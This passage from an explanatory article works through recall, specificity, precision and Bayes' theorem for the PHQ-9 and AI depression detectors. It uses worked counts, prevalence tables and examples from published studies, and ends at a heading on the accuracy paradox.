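# Precision, recall and specificity in AI depression screening: false alarms and missed cases

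## What depression screening is and where AI comes in

Depression screening means giving the same test for depression to everyone in some setting, such as a general practice, whether or not they have reported any symptoms. Its purpose is to find people whose depression a doctor would otherwise recognise late or never. The usual test is a short questionnaire. Researchers have also built artificial intelligence (AI) tools that estimate from people's voice, words or behaviour whether they are likely to be depressed. Both kinds of test flag some people who are not depressed and miss some who are. Counting these mistakes properly takes some knowledge of the illness, the questionnaire and the recordings developers use to test their software.

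### Major depression and its diagnosis

Major depressive disorder, or major depression, is a diagnosis with written criteria, unlike the everyday "depression" that can mean a bad week. Psychiatrists in many countries take these criteria from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period* (Lang, Colquhoun and colleagues, 2022), a guideline for the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, a panel of clinicians and methodologists, summarizes them. A patient must have at least five symptoms nearly every day for at least two weeks, along with significant distress or impairment. At least one symptom must be depressed mood or a loss of interest in activities. The others are a marked change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, visible restlessness or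 slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration or indecision, and thoughts of death or suicide.

In 2019, 7.8% of American adults had at least one major depressive episode, according to *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) by the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that makes recommendations on preventive care. In Canada, the yearly share among people aged 15 and over rose from 4.7% in 2012 to 7.6% in 2022, according to the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (update)*. These figures count anyone who had an episode during the year, so fewer people are in one on any given day.

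Clinicians diagnose depression by talking with the patient, since no blood test or scan can settle the diagnosis. They establish which symptoms are present, how long they have lasted and how they affect work and family. They also consider whether something else explains the symptoms, such as a thyroid disorder, a medicine or a past episode of mania. Clinicians who do this informally may well reach different answers, so researchers evaluating a test use a validated diagnostic interview, whose questions follow the diagnostic criteria point by point and whose results other researchers have checked. In a semistructured interview, a trained clinician asks set questions and follows up as needed. In a fully structured interview, the interviewer reads out fixed questions and adds no judgement.

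Such an interview is the reference standard, the method researchers treat as the truth when they evaluate a test. They use it because major depression is defined by a pattern of symptoms, duration and impairment, and the interview comes closest to applying that definition to a person. It is also separate from the test under study, which would look perfect if judged against its own score. A case is a person who has major depression according to the reference standard. The interview still relies on human judgement and can be wrong, and it is too slow to give to every clinic patient.

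### The PHQ-9

The PHQ-9, the nine-question depression form of the Patient Health Questionnaire, is the screening questionnaire most clinics know. Each question covers one of the nine symptoms in the diagnostic criteria. The patient marks how often it has been a problem over the past two weeks: not at all (0 points), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total ranges from 0 to 27. *Profiles of depression in a treatment‐seeking Hispanic population* lists the usual severity ranges, with 5 to 9 as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe. Clinics usually count 10 or more as a positive screen.

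At that cut-off, the form picked out 85% of people with major depression in the pooled studies that the USPSTF cites. Some of the disagreement with the interview comes from how the form is scored. A patient who sleeps badly and feels exhausted nearly every day (3 + 3), and who has no appetite and cannot concentrate on more than half the days (2 + 2), reaches 10 without low mood or loss of interest, and so screens positive but cannot have major depression. Five symptoms nearly every day should score 15 points, so someone with major depression who scores under 10 has usually described the same two weeks differently on the form and in the interview.

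Two shorter versions are common. The PHQ-2 keeps only the questions on mood and interest, and some clinics use it to decide who should fill in the full form. The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm, so its maximum score is 24. Its usual cut-off is also 10.

### Screening, diagnosis and a doctor's suspicion

The same questions can serve different purposes, which Lang and colleagues distinguish by what the clinician does with the answers. A doctor provides ordinary care if she asks a patient about mood and interest in nearly the words of the PHQ-9, then decides what to do in light of everything else she knows about him. If she asks every patient in the practice those questions and has decided in advance what happens to anyone who scores at or above the cut-off, she is screening. Once she suspects depression in a particular patient and starts to investigate,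 she is engaged in diagnosis, whether or not she uses a questionnaire.

Depression screening is for people with no recognised symptoms, so it excludes those who already have a diagnosis or have come for help with their mood. A positive screen is not a diagnosis, and the USPSTF holds that every positive result should lead to further assessment, which people below the cut-off normally don't get. The case for screening is that doctors miss many cases. According to an estimate quoted by the USPSTF, they identify only about half of patients with major depression. Whether screening helps is disputed. The USPSTF recommends it for all adults, while the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care recommends against it.

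The distinction also applies to software. A program that analyses every clinic visit and alerts the doctor when a score passes a fixed threshold is a screening test. The same program is a diagnostic aid when it is used on patients whom doctors have already referred to a psychiatrist. Depression is far more common among those patients, so the same error rates have very different consequences in the two settings.

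### What AI tools work from

Researchers have built AI models to detect depression from many kinds of data, including what people say, write and do. In *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis*, Macky Aleagha, Zohari and Haghir Chehreghani (2025) sorted 55 studies by input: 21 used text, 18 used brain scans or recordings of brain activity, 15 combined several inputs, and one used voice alone. Brain imaging is impractical for testing everyone in a waiting room, so the cheaper inputs are the ones that matter for screening.

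Some tools measure features of the voice, such as pitch, energy and speaking rate. Others analyze the words in an interview transcript. Tools can also use timing, because depressed people tend to answer more slowly and pause for longer. In *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) built a detector from 24 measures of who spoke when, with no information about what anyone said. Other tools use clinical notes from electronic records, or data from wearables and smartphones, which track movement and bodily signals over days or weeks.

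Recorded doctor's visits are a newer source, now that some practices record consultations so that software can draft the notes. They are harder to use because the conversation is mostly about something else. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) used 1,108 visits to 12 primary care clinics in the Puget Sound region of the United States, from a trial that ran between 2002 and 2006. In 253 of the visits (23%), the patient had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. Chen and colleagues find the method attractive because it requires nothing extra from patients, who may be tired of forms or keep quiet about their mood because of stigma, fear of losing autonomy or lack of trust.

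*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rule-based chatbots from generative ones. A rule-based chatbot follows a fixed decision tree and administers a standard questionnaire. If that questionnaire is the PHQ-9, the chatbot is for most purposes the PHQ-9 on a screen and should make much the same errors. A generative chatbot runs on a large language model. It can hold an open conversation and interpret what the person writes, so it can make errors that a questionnaire would not.

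### From input to score to flag

Whatever the input, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) turns it into a single number. A threshold then turns that number into a yes or no.

One of the simpler systems that Chen and colleagues tested makes the steps easy to follow. Software first counts what percentage of the words in a visit fall into each of a list of categories, such as sadness, family or leisure. A statistical model then multiplies each percentage by a weight and adds up the results. Developers do not choose the weights by hand. The model is fitted to visits for which the PHQ-9 result is already known, so that categories more common in depressed patients' visits tend to get positive weights. Here sad words and talk of substances pushed the total up, while a positive tone and talk of family and leisure pulled it down. A formula finally squeezes the total, z, into the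 range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In an invented example, if the words of one visit add up to z = 0.5, the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.62. The visit is flagged at a threshold of 0.50 but not at 0.70.

Larger models produce the number in a less transparent way. The same team gave the transcripts to GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, and told it to act as an experienced psychiatrist and return only a decimal between 0 (low risk) and 1 (high risk). The model had seen no labelled examples from the study.

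A detector's score ranks people, and somebody has to choose the threshold for flagging them. A score of 0.62 does not necessarily mean a 62% chance of depression. Kang and colleagues trained three detectors on the same interviews and looked for the threshold at which each worked best, which was 0.50 for timing, 0.524 for words and 0.65 for voice. The timing and word detectors would flag a participant who scored 0.60 on all three, but the voice detector would not. The PHQ-9 works the same way, with a total score and a threshold of 10.

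### The false alarm and the missed case

A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the test flags someone who does not have depression. For example, a 50-year-old warehouse worker might see his doctor about back pain that has kept him awake for a month. He speaks slowly and says more than once that he is worn out. The software scores the visit at 0.71, above its threshold of 0.50, and flags him. Two weeks later, a psychologist interviews him and finds that he is cheerful enough when the pain eases, still looks forward to Saturday's football, and does not meet the criteria for depression.

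A missed case, or false negative, is a person with depression whom the test does not flag. Suppose a retired teacher comes in to have her blood pressure checked. For two months she has enjoyed nothing, woken at four in the morning, eaten little, been unable to follow any book she opens and thought herself a burden on her daughter, and she now struggles to get through the day. She doesn't want this in her medical record, so she talks about the weather and says she is fine. The software scores the visit at 0.18, too low to flag her, and she goes home.

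Clinicians tend to discover the warehouse worker's false alarm because the flag sends him to an assessment, but nobody discovers the teacher's missed case unless she comes back or someone happens to ask. A clinic that assessed only its flagged patients could therefore count its false alarms but not its missed cases. To count both, researchers have to apply the reference standard to people the test did not flag as well as to those it did.

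### DAIC-WOZ, the shared test bed

Recordings of people talking about their mental health are private and expensive to collect, so many AI studies use the same set, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ), from the Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) at the University of Southern California. The institute's *DAIC-WOZ Database* page describes 189 sessions of 7 to 33 minutes, 16 on average, each with a transcript, the participant's audio and data on facial features. The participants spoke with Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer controlled by a person in another room, which is why the name includes "Wizard of Oz".

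The corpus became a standard benchmark through a series of public competitions, including the one that Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues (2016) describe in *AVEC 2016*. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) gives its predefined split as 107 interviews for training a model, 35 for development, where researchers adjust settings such as the threshold, and 47 for the final test. Because the organisers originally withheld the test labels, many papers compare systems on the 35 development interviews, which is a very small sample for comparing systems.

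The share of depressed participants is much higher than in the general population. After Kang and colleagues excluded sessions with known faults, such as audio out of step with the transcript, 55 of the remaining 180 participants (about 30%) counted as depressed. In the development group, 12 of 33 did, so each additional depressed person a detector finds or misses changes the share it finds by about 8 percentage points.

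An extended version, E-DAIC, is still in wide use. According to *SIGMA* (2026), the organisers recruited its 275 adult participants from the general population and among veterans through online advertisements and flyers, without regard to diagnosis. Ellie ran without a human operator in some sessions, including all those in the test group.

DAIC-WOZ participants count as depressed if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Despite the "interview" in the corpus's name, this label doesn't come from a diagnostic interview, so an error on DAIC-WOZ is a disagreement with a questionnaire. If the warehouse worker had taken part, he would have scored 6 points for sleeplessness and exhaustion nearly every day, and could have scored another 4 for slow speech and trouble concentrating through the pain, each on more than half the days. With 10 points he would have counted as depressed, and a program that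 flagged him would have been marked correct. The teacher might have answered "not at all" to every question, and a program that passed her over would also have been marked correct.

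## Recall, specificity and precision, worked out on 100 patients

In its *Guideline on instrument-based screening for depression in adults* (2025), the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care forecasts what would happen if doctors screened 100 patients with the PHQ-9 and flagged everyone who scored 10 or more. The forecast draws on pooled results from many studies that gave the same people both the PHQ-9 and a diagnostic interview. It assumes a prevalence of 11%, meaning that 11 of the 100 have depression. The panel expects 9 true positives (people with depression whom the form flags), 2 missed cases, 13 false alarms and 76 true negatives (people without depression whom the form does not flag).

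Medical researchers set out such counts in a two-by-two table, which computer scientists call a confusion matrix.

| | Depression | No depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (PHQ-9 of 10 or more)** | 9 true positives | 13 false alarms | 22 |
| **Not flagged (PHQ-9 under 10)** | 2 missed cases | 76 true negatives | 78 |
| **Total** | 11 | 89 | 100 |

Everyone in a column has the same true state, and everyone in a row has the same test result. Each of the common rates is one cell divided by its column or row total.

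### Recall and specificity

A health planner who wants to know how many depressed patients the form will find needs only the first column. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of cases that the test flags:

recall = true positives / (true positives + missed cases) = 9 / (9 + 2) = 82%

The other 2 of the 11 cases were missed, which gives a false negative rate, or miss rate, of 18%. Recall is calculated only from the 11 people with depression, not the 89 without it, so a form that flagged all 100 patients would have a recall of 100%.

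If the planner wants to know how many healthy people the form will leave alone, she needs the second column. Specificity is the share of people without depression whom the test does not flag:

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false alarms) = 76 / (76 + 13) = 85%

The remaining 13 of the 89 give a false positive rate of 15%, which always equals 100% minus the specificity. Medical researchers report specificity and recall together because a form that flagged nobody would have a specificity of 100% and a recall of zero.

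### Precision and negative predictive value

Recall and specificity both start from the patient's true state, which the doctor does not know on the day of the screening. She has only the result. If it is positive, she wants to know how likely it is that this patient has depression, and for that she needs the first row. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are cases:

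precision = true positives / (true positives + false alarms) = 9 / (9 + 13) = 41%

The other 13 of the 22 flagged patients (59%) make up the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are false.

For a patient with a negative result she needs the second row. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have depression:

negative predictive value = true negatives / (true negatives + missed cases) = 76 / (76 + 2) = 97%

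Both figures are easier to interpret alongside the chance of depression before screening, which is 11% for a patient picked at random from this group. A positive result raises that chance to 41%, and a negative result lowers it to about 3%. The fact that 97% of unflagged patients are free of depression is less impressive than it sounds, because if the doctor flagged patients by coin toss, about 89% of those she left unflagged would still be free of it.

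The four rates have different denominators (11, 89, 22 and 78), so each mistake counts against only two of them. A false alarm, such as the warehouse worker with the bad back, counts against specificity and precision. A missed case, such as the retired teacher, counts against recall and negative predictive value.

### Where the four counts come from

The counts are rounded. The pooled figures behind them match those of Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, who combined the individual records of 44,503 people from 100 studies. In the 47 studies that used a semistructured interview, the kind closest to a clinician's own assessment, recall and specificity at a cut-off of 10 were both 85%. With 11 cases and 89 people without depression, that gives:

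- true positives: 0.85 × 11 = 9.35
- missed cases: 0.15 × 11 = 1.65
- true negatives: 0.85 × 89 = 75.65
- false alarms: 0.15 × 89 = 13.35

These are the Task Force's numbers, rounded to the nearest whole person. Rounding lowers recall from 85% to 82%, because each of the 11 cases counts for 9 percentage points. Among 10,000 patients, the unrounded rates would give 935 true positives, 165 missed cases, 1,335 false alarms and 7,565 true negatives. Recall and specificity would then both be 85%, precision 41% and negative predictive value 98%.

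Rounding also explains a discrepancy in a web tool for clinicians that Levis, Dehtiarova and colleagues describe in *depressionscreening100.com/phq*. A clinician enters a prevalence and a cut-off, and the tool fills in a diagram of 100 people. For a prevalence of 10% and a cut-off of 10, it shows 22 positive screens, 9 of them cases, and gives the precision as 39%, although 9/22 is 41%. The tool evidently calculates the percentage before rounding the numbers of people.

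Other uncertainties matter more than rounding. Negeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for specificity of 82% to 87%, a range that allows for the limited size of the samples. Among 89 people without depression, that means about 12 to 16 false alarms. Their specificity figure also includes some people who already had a diagnosis or were in treatment, whom a clinic would not screen. Without those people, specificity rose to 89% and recall did not change. At a prevalence of 11%, a specificity of 89% means about 10 false alarms per 100 patients and a precision of 49%. These figures may be better estimates for a clinic that screens only people with no known mental health problem.

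The choice of interview also changes the counts. In studies that used a fully structured interview (excluding one brief interview that the team analysed separately), recall was 64% and specificity was 88%. For the same 100 patients, that would mean 7 true positives, 4 missed cases, 11 false alarms and 78 true negatives. Negeri and colleagues attribute the lower recall to fully structured interviews diagnosing depression in a substantial number of people who do not have it. When such a person scores under 10 on the form, the researchers record a missed case.

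### Two ways to count false alarms

The 13 false alarms are 15% of the 89 people without depression but 59% of the 22 people flagged. The most common confusion about these rates is between those two percentages. Someone who reads that the PHQ-9 has a false positive rate of 15% may well conclude that 15% of its flags are wrong, when in this group 59% are.

The two percentages differ so much because people without depression outnumber the cases by about eight to one. The form flags most of a small group, which gives 9 people, and a small part of a large group, which gives 13. In the notation of probability, where the bar means "given", the two rates are:

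false positive rate = P(flag | no depression) = 13/89 = 15%

false discovery rate = P(no depression | flag) = 13/22 = 59%

Statisticians call swapping the two sides of a conditional probability the error of the transposed conditional. In *Clinicians' Misunderstanding of Probabilities Makes Them Like Backwards Probabilities Such As Sensitivity* (2017), the biostatistician Frank Harrell describes it as rampant in research. According to Levis and colleagues, some clinicians who see a high sensitivity and specificity believe that a positive result is "virtually diagnostic", even when precision is low. The team built its diagram of 100 people to counter this belief, because a doctor can see at a glance that 9 of 22 is less than half.

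The gap can be wider still. *Detecting Depression in Patients with Coronary Heart Disease* tested the PHQ-9 on 730 heart patients in primary care not previously identified as depressed. At a cut-off of 10, recall was 84.4% and specificity 89.8%, about as good as in the pooled studies or slightly better. The false positive rate was 10%, but precision was 27.6%, so 72% of the flags were false. These percentages correspond to the form flagging 27 of 32 patients with a depressive disorder and 71 of 698 without one.

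Missed cases can cause the same confusion. The 2 missed cases among the 100 patients are 18% of the people with depression, but only 3% of the people without a flag (the false omission rate). A company selling this tool could truthfully advertise that 97% of the people the tool clears do not have depression, and a buyer might not realise that it misses almost one case in five.

### Why doctors and computer scientists use different words

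Medical researchers use sensitivity and specificity, while computer scientists use precision and recall. Sensitivity and recall are the same measure, but specificity and precision differ because the two fields developed around different problems.

The biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947 as measures of how well a diagnostic test works, as Feinstein (1975) recounts in *XXXI. On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*. Researchers who evaluate a new test often begin with people whose diagnosis they have already confirmed. They might recruit 100 patients with an illness and 100 without it, and see how many in each group test positive. Such a study can yield sensitivity and specificity, but not a meaningful precision, because the researchers themselves decided that half of the participants would be ill. *Biomedical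 nerdview*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that biomedical researchers who were asked what sensitivity and specificity mean most often said they always have to look them up.

Precision and recall come from research on document search. Suppose a collection holds a million documents, 50 of them relevant to a query, and a search returns 30 documents, 20 of them relevant. Its precision is 20/30, or 67%, and its recall is 20/50, or 40%. Its specificity is 99.999%, because it left out nearly all of the 999,950 irrelevant documents. A search that returned the same 20 relevant documents along with 1,000 irrelevant ones would still have a specificity of 99.9%, but its precision would be 2%. Specificity is nearly the same for both searches, and in a real collection nobody knows exactly how many irrelevant documents there are. Computer scientists therefore settled on precision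 and recall, which don't count true negatives.

Many of the people who build AI depression detectors trained in computer science, and they often report precision and recall, or F1, a single score that combines the two. These measures leave out the true negatives, even when the data include them. In a set of 180 interviews where every participant has a label, researchers can count the true negatives as easily as the other three cells.

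### What each pair leaves out, and how to recover it

Precision and recall alone don't show how often a tool wrongly flags people without depression. If 900 more people without depression joined the 100 patients and the form flagged none of them, precision would stay at 41% and recall at 82%, but specificity would rise from 85% to 99%.

*Utility and limitations of PHQ-9 in a clinic specializing in psychiatric care* gives all four counts for 153 real patients at a cut-off of 10: 47 true positives, 3 missed cases, 52 false alarms and 51 true negatives. The condition to detect was a current major depressive episode. Recall was 94% and precision 47%, both higher than among the 100 screened patients. But the form also flagged half of the clinic patients who were not in a depressive episode, which those two figures don't show. These false alarms plausibly arose because people with other psychiatric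 conditions also sleep badly and struggle to concentrate.

| Group | Share who are cases | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 screened patients | 11% | 82% | 85% | 41% | 97% |
| 730 heart patients | 4% | 84% | 90% | 28% | 99% |
| 153 psychiatric patients | 33% | 94% | 50% | 47% | 94% |

Readers who see only sensitivity and specificity would correctly conclude that the form separates people with depression from people without it better among the heart patients than in the psychiatric clinic. But they could not tell that a flag was much more likely to be correct in the clinic, or how many flags the staff would have to follow up.

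Anyone who knows the prevalence in the group can work out the missing rate. To get precision from recall and specificity, with every rate written as a fraction of 1:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of everyone tested who are true positives, and the denominator adds the share who are false alarms. With the pooled PHQ-9 figures and a prevalence of 11%, precision is (0.85 × 0.11) / (0.85 × 0.11 + 0.15 × 0.89) = 0.0935 / 0.227, or 41%.

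To get specificity from precision and recall:

specificity = 1 − (recall × prevalence × (1 − precision)) / (precision × (1 − prevalence))

Rebuilding the table is often easier. Suppose an invented detector has 80% precision and 80% recall on the 180 usable DAIC-WOZ participants, 55 of whom count as depressed. It finds 80% of the 55, or 44 people, and misses 11. Those 44 are 80% of its flags, so it raises 55 flags, 11 of them false alarms. That leaves 114 true negatives among the 125 participants who do not count as depressed, a specificity of 91%.

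If 90 of the 180 had been depressed, the same precision and recall would mean 72 true positives and 18 false alarms among the 90 people without depression, a specificity of only 80%. Calculating specificity from precision and recall therefore requires the prevalence in the group on which the developers measured them. Using the prevalence in the general population, or in the clinic that plans to use the tool, would give the wrong specificity.

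The same arithmetic can expose a mistake in a paper. Suppose developers report a recall of 90% and a precision of 20% in a group where 30% of people are depressed. Out of every 100 people, the detector would find 27 of the 30 cases. For those 27 to be 20% of the flags, it would also have to raise 108 false alarms, but only 70 people don't have depression. At least one of the three figures must be wrong.

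## How the share of depressed patients changes precision

The PHQ-9's flags were right 41% of the time among the 100 patients in the Canadian forecast but only 28% of the time among the 730 heart patients, even though its recall and specificity were about as good or better in that group. Precision was lower among the heart patients because only 4% of them were depressed, compared with 11% in the forecast.

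### Bayes' theorem

The rule that connects precision to prevalence is Bayes' theorem. Write D for having depression and F for getting a flag, and consider the share of everyone tested who have both. There are two ways to calculate it. One takes the share of people with depression and multiplies it by the share of them whom the test flags, P(D) × P(F | D). The other takes the share of people with a flag and multiplies it by the share of them who have depression, P(F) × P(D | F). Both products describe the same people, so they are equal, and dividing by P(F) gives the theorem:

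P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F)

Here P(D | F) is precision, P(F | D) is recall, P(D) is prevalence, and P(F) is the share of everyone whom the test flags, rightly or wrongly. Writing P(F) in terms of recall, specificity and prevalence turns the theorem into the formula that gave a precision of 41% for the 100 patients.

### The odds form and the likelihood ratio

A second version of the theorem uses odds and is easier to calculate by hand. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so an 11% chance of depression is odds of 11 to 89, or 0.124. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

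The theorem also holds for people without depression, whose share of the flags is P(F | no D) × P(no D) / P(F). Dividing the equation for people with depression by this one cancels P(F) and leaves:

odds of depression after a flag = odds before the test × recall / (1 − specificity)

The fraction at the end is the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the test is to flag a person with depression as a person without it. For a test with recall and specificity of 85%, it is 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.67. Among the 100 patients, a positive result raises the odds of depression from 0.124 to 0.124 × 5.67 = 0.70, which gives a precision of 0.70 / 1.70 = 41%, as before.

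When the test does not flag someone, the multiplier for the odds of depression is the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − recall) / specificity. Here it is 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.18, which lowers the probability of depression from 11% to about 2%.

The positive likelihood ratio depends much more on avoiding false alarms than on finding depressed patients. In *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression*, a study of 676 chronic-care patients in South African primary care, the PHQ-9 had a recall of 42% and a specificity of 96.5% at a cut-off of 10. Its likelihood ratio was 11.9, about twice that of a test with 85% recall and 85% specificity. These rates correspond to 53 flagged patients, 32 of whom were depressed, so precision was 60% even though the questionnaire missed more than half of the depressed patients.

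### One test at five prevalences

The table shows what a test with 85% recall and 85% specificity would do among 10,000 people.

| Prevalence | Cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 425 | 1,425 | 23% | 99% |
| 10% | 850 | 1,350 | 39% | 98% |
| 20% | 1,700 | 1,200 | 59% | 96% |
| 30% | 2,550 | 1,050 | 71% | 93% |
| 50% | 4,250 | 750 | 85% | 85% |

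From the top row to the bottom, the number of depressed patients flagged grows tenfold because there are ten times as many to find. False alarms fall by about half because there are fewer people without depression to flag by mistake. As precision rises, the negative predictive value falls, so not being flagged is least reassuring where depression is most common.

Precision matches the test's 85% only in the bottom row, where half of the people tested are depressed. Anyone who expects 85% of such a test's flags to be right is assuming, probably without noticing, that depression is this common in the group tested.

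The same arithmetic applies to a single patient. If a doctor puts the chance of depression at 30% because a patient has become withdrawn and tearful, a flag raises it to 71%. If the patient has given the doctor no reason for concern and the chance is 5%, the same flag raises it to 23%.

### How specific a test would have to be

A clinic can also choose the precision it wants and work out the specificity its test needs. Suppose it would accept one false alarm for every depressed patient flagged, which is a precision of 50%. At 10% prevalence, 1,000 of every 10,000 patients are depressed, and a test with 85% recall flags 850 of them. The test can then wrongly flag at most 850 of the 9,000 patients without depression, or 9.4%, so its specificity must be at least 90.6%.

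At 5% prevalence, only 500 people are depressed, and the test flags 425 of them. For half of its flags to be right, it can raise at most 425 false alarms among the other 9,500 people, which takes a specificity of 95.5%. For four out of five flags to be right, it would need a specificity of 97.6% at 10% prevalence and 98.9% at 5%.

Raising recall instead would not improve precision much. A test that found every case but still had 85% specificity would have a precision of only 43% at 10% prevalence and 26% at 5%. The PHQ-9's pooled specificity among people with no existing diagnosis or treatment is 89%, just short of what the clinic would need for 50% precision at 10% prevalence.

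### How common depression is in different settings

To find the row of the table that applies, a clinic needs to know what share of its patients are depressed when they are tested. Published figures often measure something slightly different.

In the United States, 7.4% of adults had a major depressive episode in the past year, down from 8.5% in 2021, according to SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026). SAMHSA, the federal agency for mental health and addiction services, collected self-reported answers from more than 60,000 people. The 7.4% includes people who had recovered by the time they answered, so it is too high to use as the prevalence on the day of a test.

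In *Common mental health conditions*, Liubertiene, Sloman and colleagues used a structured interview about the past week and found a depressive episode in 3.8% of adults in England in 2023/4. The share was 7.4% among women aged 16 to 24 and 2.5% among women aged 75 and over. Both estimates have wide margins of error. If recall and specificity were 85% in both groups, about 31% of flags would be correct among the younger women and about 13% among the older women.

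Questionnaire scores give much higher numbers. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) reports that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 and over scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 between August 2021 and August 2023. The report calls this the prevalence of depression, but it is the share of people who would screen positive, including false alarms. In the Canadian forecast, 22 of the 100 patients screened positive and only 11 had depression. The 13.1% figure also means the PHQ-9's specificity in the general population must be above 85%, because at 85% about 15% of people would score 10 or more even if nobody were depressed.

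Using a semistructured interview, the South African study found a current major depressive episode in about 11% of its primary care patients, the same prevalence the Canadian Task Force assumed. Prevalence differs a good deal in other clinics. *Under detection of depression in primary care settings*, a review of studies from low- and middle-income countries, gives a pooled prevalence of 21.6% for two studies that used semistructured interviews and a prevalence of 11.6% for one that used a fully structured interview.

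These primary care figures can include patients whose doctors already know they are depressed, and screening is not meant for them. If 10 of 100 patients are depressed and the doctor has recognised 5 of them, in line with the USPSTF's estimate that doctors identify about half, then 5 of the 95 people left to screen are depressed, or 5.3%. The 4% rate among the heart patients, none of whom had known depression, is consistent with this. The 5% row may therefore be more realistic than the 10% row for screening in primary care.

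Depression is far more common in some specialist clinics. *Prevalence of Depression and Anxiety Among Adults With Chronic Pain* reports major depressive disorder in 41.1% of adults with chronic pain recruited in clinical settings, compared with 10.1% of people in the control samples. For head and neck cancer, *A comprehensive examination of mental health* gives a pooled figure of 19.5% with clinically significant symptoms, but the estimates ranged from 9% to 49% depending on the instrument. A cancer clinic that took its prevalence from just one of the pooled studies could badly misjudge the precision of its screening.

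The next table applies the 85% test to the groups in which researchers diagnosed depression directly and did not rely on a questionnaire score.

| Group | Prevalence of depression | Precision of a test with 85% recall and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in England | 3.8% | 18% |
| Chronic-care patients in South African primary care | 11.5% | 42% |
| Primary care patients in two studies from low- and middle-income countries | 21.6% | 61% |
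| Chronic pain patients in clinical samples | 41.1% | 80% |

### What this means for AI in wearables

*The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI models that use data from devices such as wristbands, which record movement, sleep or heart rate. Across 14 studies in which models had to tell depressed people from healthy ones, pooled recall was 89% and specificity 93%. The positive likelihood ratio is therefore 0.89 / 0.07 = 12.7, more than twice that of the 85% test.

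The team then calculated how the screening result would change the probability of depression for a person who started at 20%. They used a Fagan nomogram, a chart that combines the probability before a test with the test's likelihood ratio to give the probability afterwards. The probability rose to 76% after a flag and fell to 3% without one.

Liu and colleagues call the 76% a "positive likelihood ratio" and the 3% a "negative likelihood ratio", but both are post-test probabilities, the chance of depression once the result is known. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a test result multiplies the odds of depression. It has no upper limit, and it stays the same at any prevalence as long as recall and specificity do. A post-test probability cannot exceed 100% and is calculated for a particular prevalence. A clinician who took 0.76 as the likelihood ratio would wrongly calculate that a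 flag lowers a patient's chance of depression from 20% to 16%.

Since the 76% depends on the assumed 20%, it changes with the clinic:

| Prevalence | Odds before the test | Odds after a flag (× 12.7) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.250 | 3.18 | 76% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 1.41 | 59% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.67 | 40% |

These figures are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for specificity is 87% to 96%, which puts precision at 10% prevalence anywhere from 43% to 71%. In their discussion section, Liu and colleagues give the specificity as 91% instead of 93%, and that difference alone would lower precision at 10% prevalence from 59% to 52%.

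They also pooled two studies of models that predict depressive episodes. Recall was 86%, almost as high as for detection, but specificity was only 65%. That gives a positive likelihood ratio of 2.5, so at 20% prevalence only 38% of flags would be correct.

The detection studies had a much larger share of depressed participants than any of these prevalences. Of the 16 studies in the whole review, 11 used the same public dataset, Depresjon, in which 23 of the 55 participants (42%) were depressed. In a Japanese study, 40 of 69 participants (58%) were depressed. A Korean study counted 600 samples of data from 20 participants, and 430 of the samples (72%) came from the depressed group. With the pooled recall and specificity, precision would be 90% at Depresjon's share, 95% at the Japanese study's and 97% at the Korean study's.

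### Moving a precision figure into a clinic

Unlike recall and specificity, precision depends on the ratio of depressed to healthy people in the study. If researchers recruit 50 of each, the odds that a participant is depressed are 1 to 1 before the test, and no clinic that screens everybody has patients in that proportion.

If a company reports a precision of 90% from a study in which half the participants are depressed, the odds of depression are 1 to 1 before the test and 9 to 1 after a flag, so the likelihood ratio is 9. In a clinic where 10% of patients are depressed, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 9 makes them even, so half of the flags will be wrong. At 5% prevalence, 68% of the flags will be wrong.

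The conversion needs the prevalence in the company's own sample, and it assumes that recall and specificity stay the same in the clinic. They often don't, because the tired, anxious and physically ill people in a waiting room are harder to tell from depressed patients than healthy volunteers are. Even the 50% is therefore probably too high.

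## Why accuracy misleads, and what F1 does and does not fix

In the Canadian Task Force's forecast for 100 patients screened with the PHQ-9, the form correctly classifies 9 of the 11 people with depression and 76 of the 89 without it. Its accuracy, the share of all people whom a test classifies correctly, is therefore 85%. A doctor who did not use the form and declared all 100 patients free of depression would have an accuracy of 89%, but would miss all 11 people with depression.

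### The accuracy paradox

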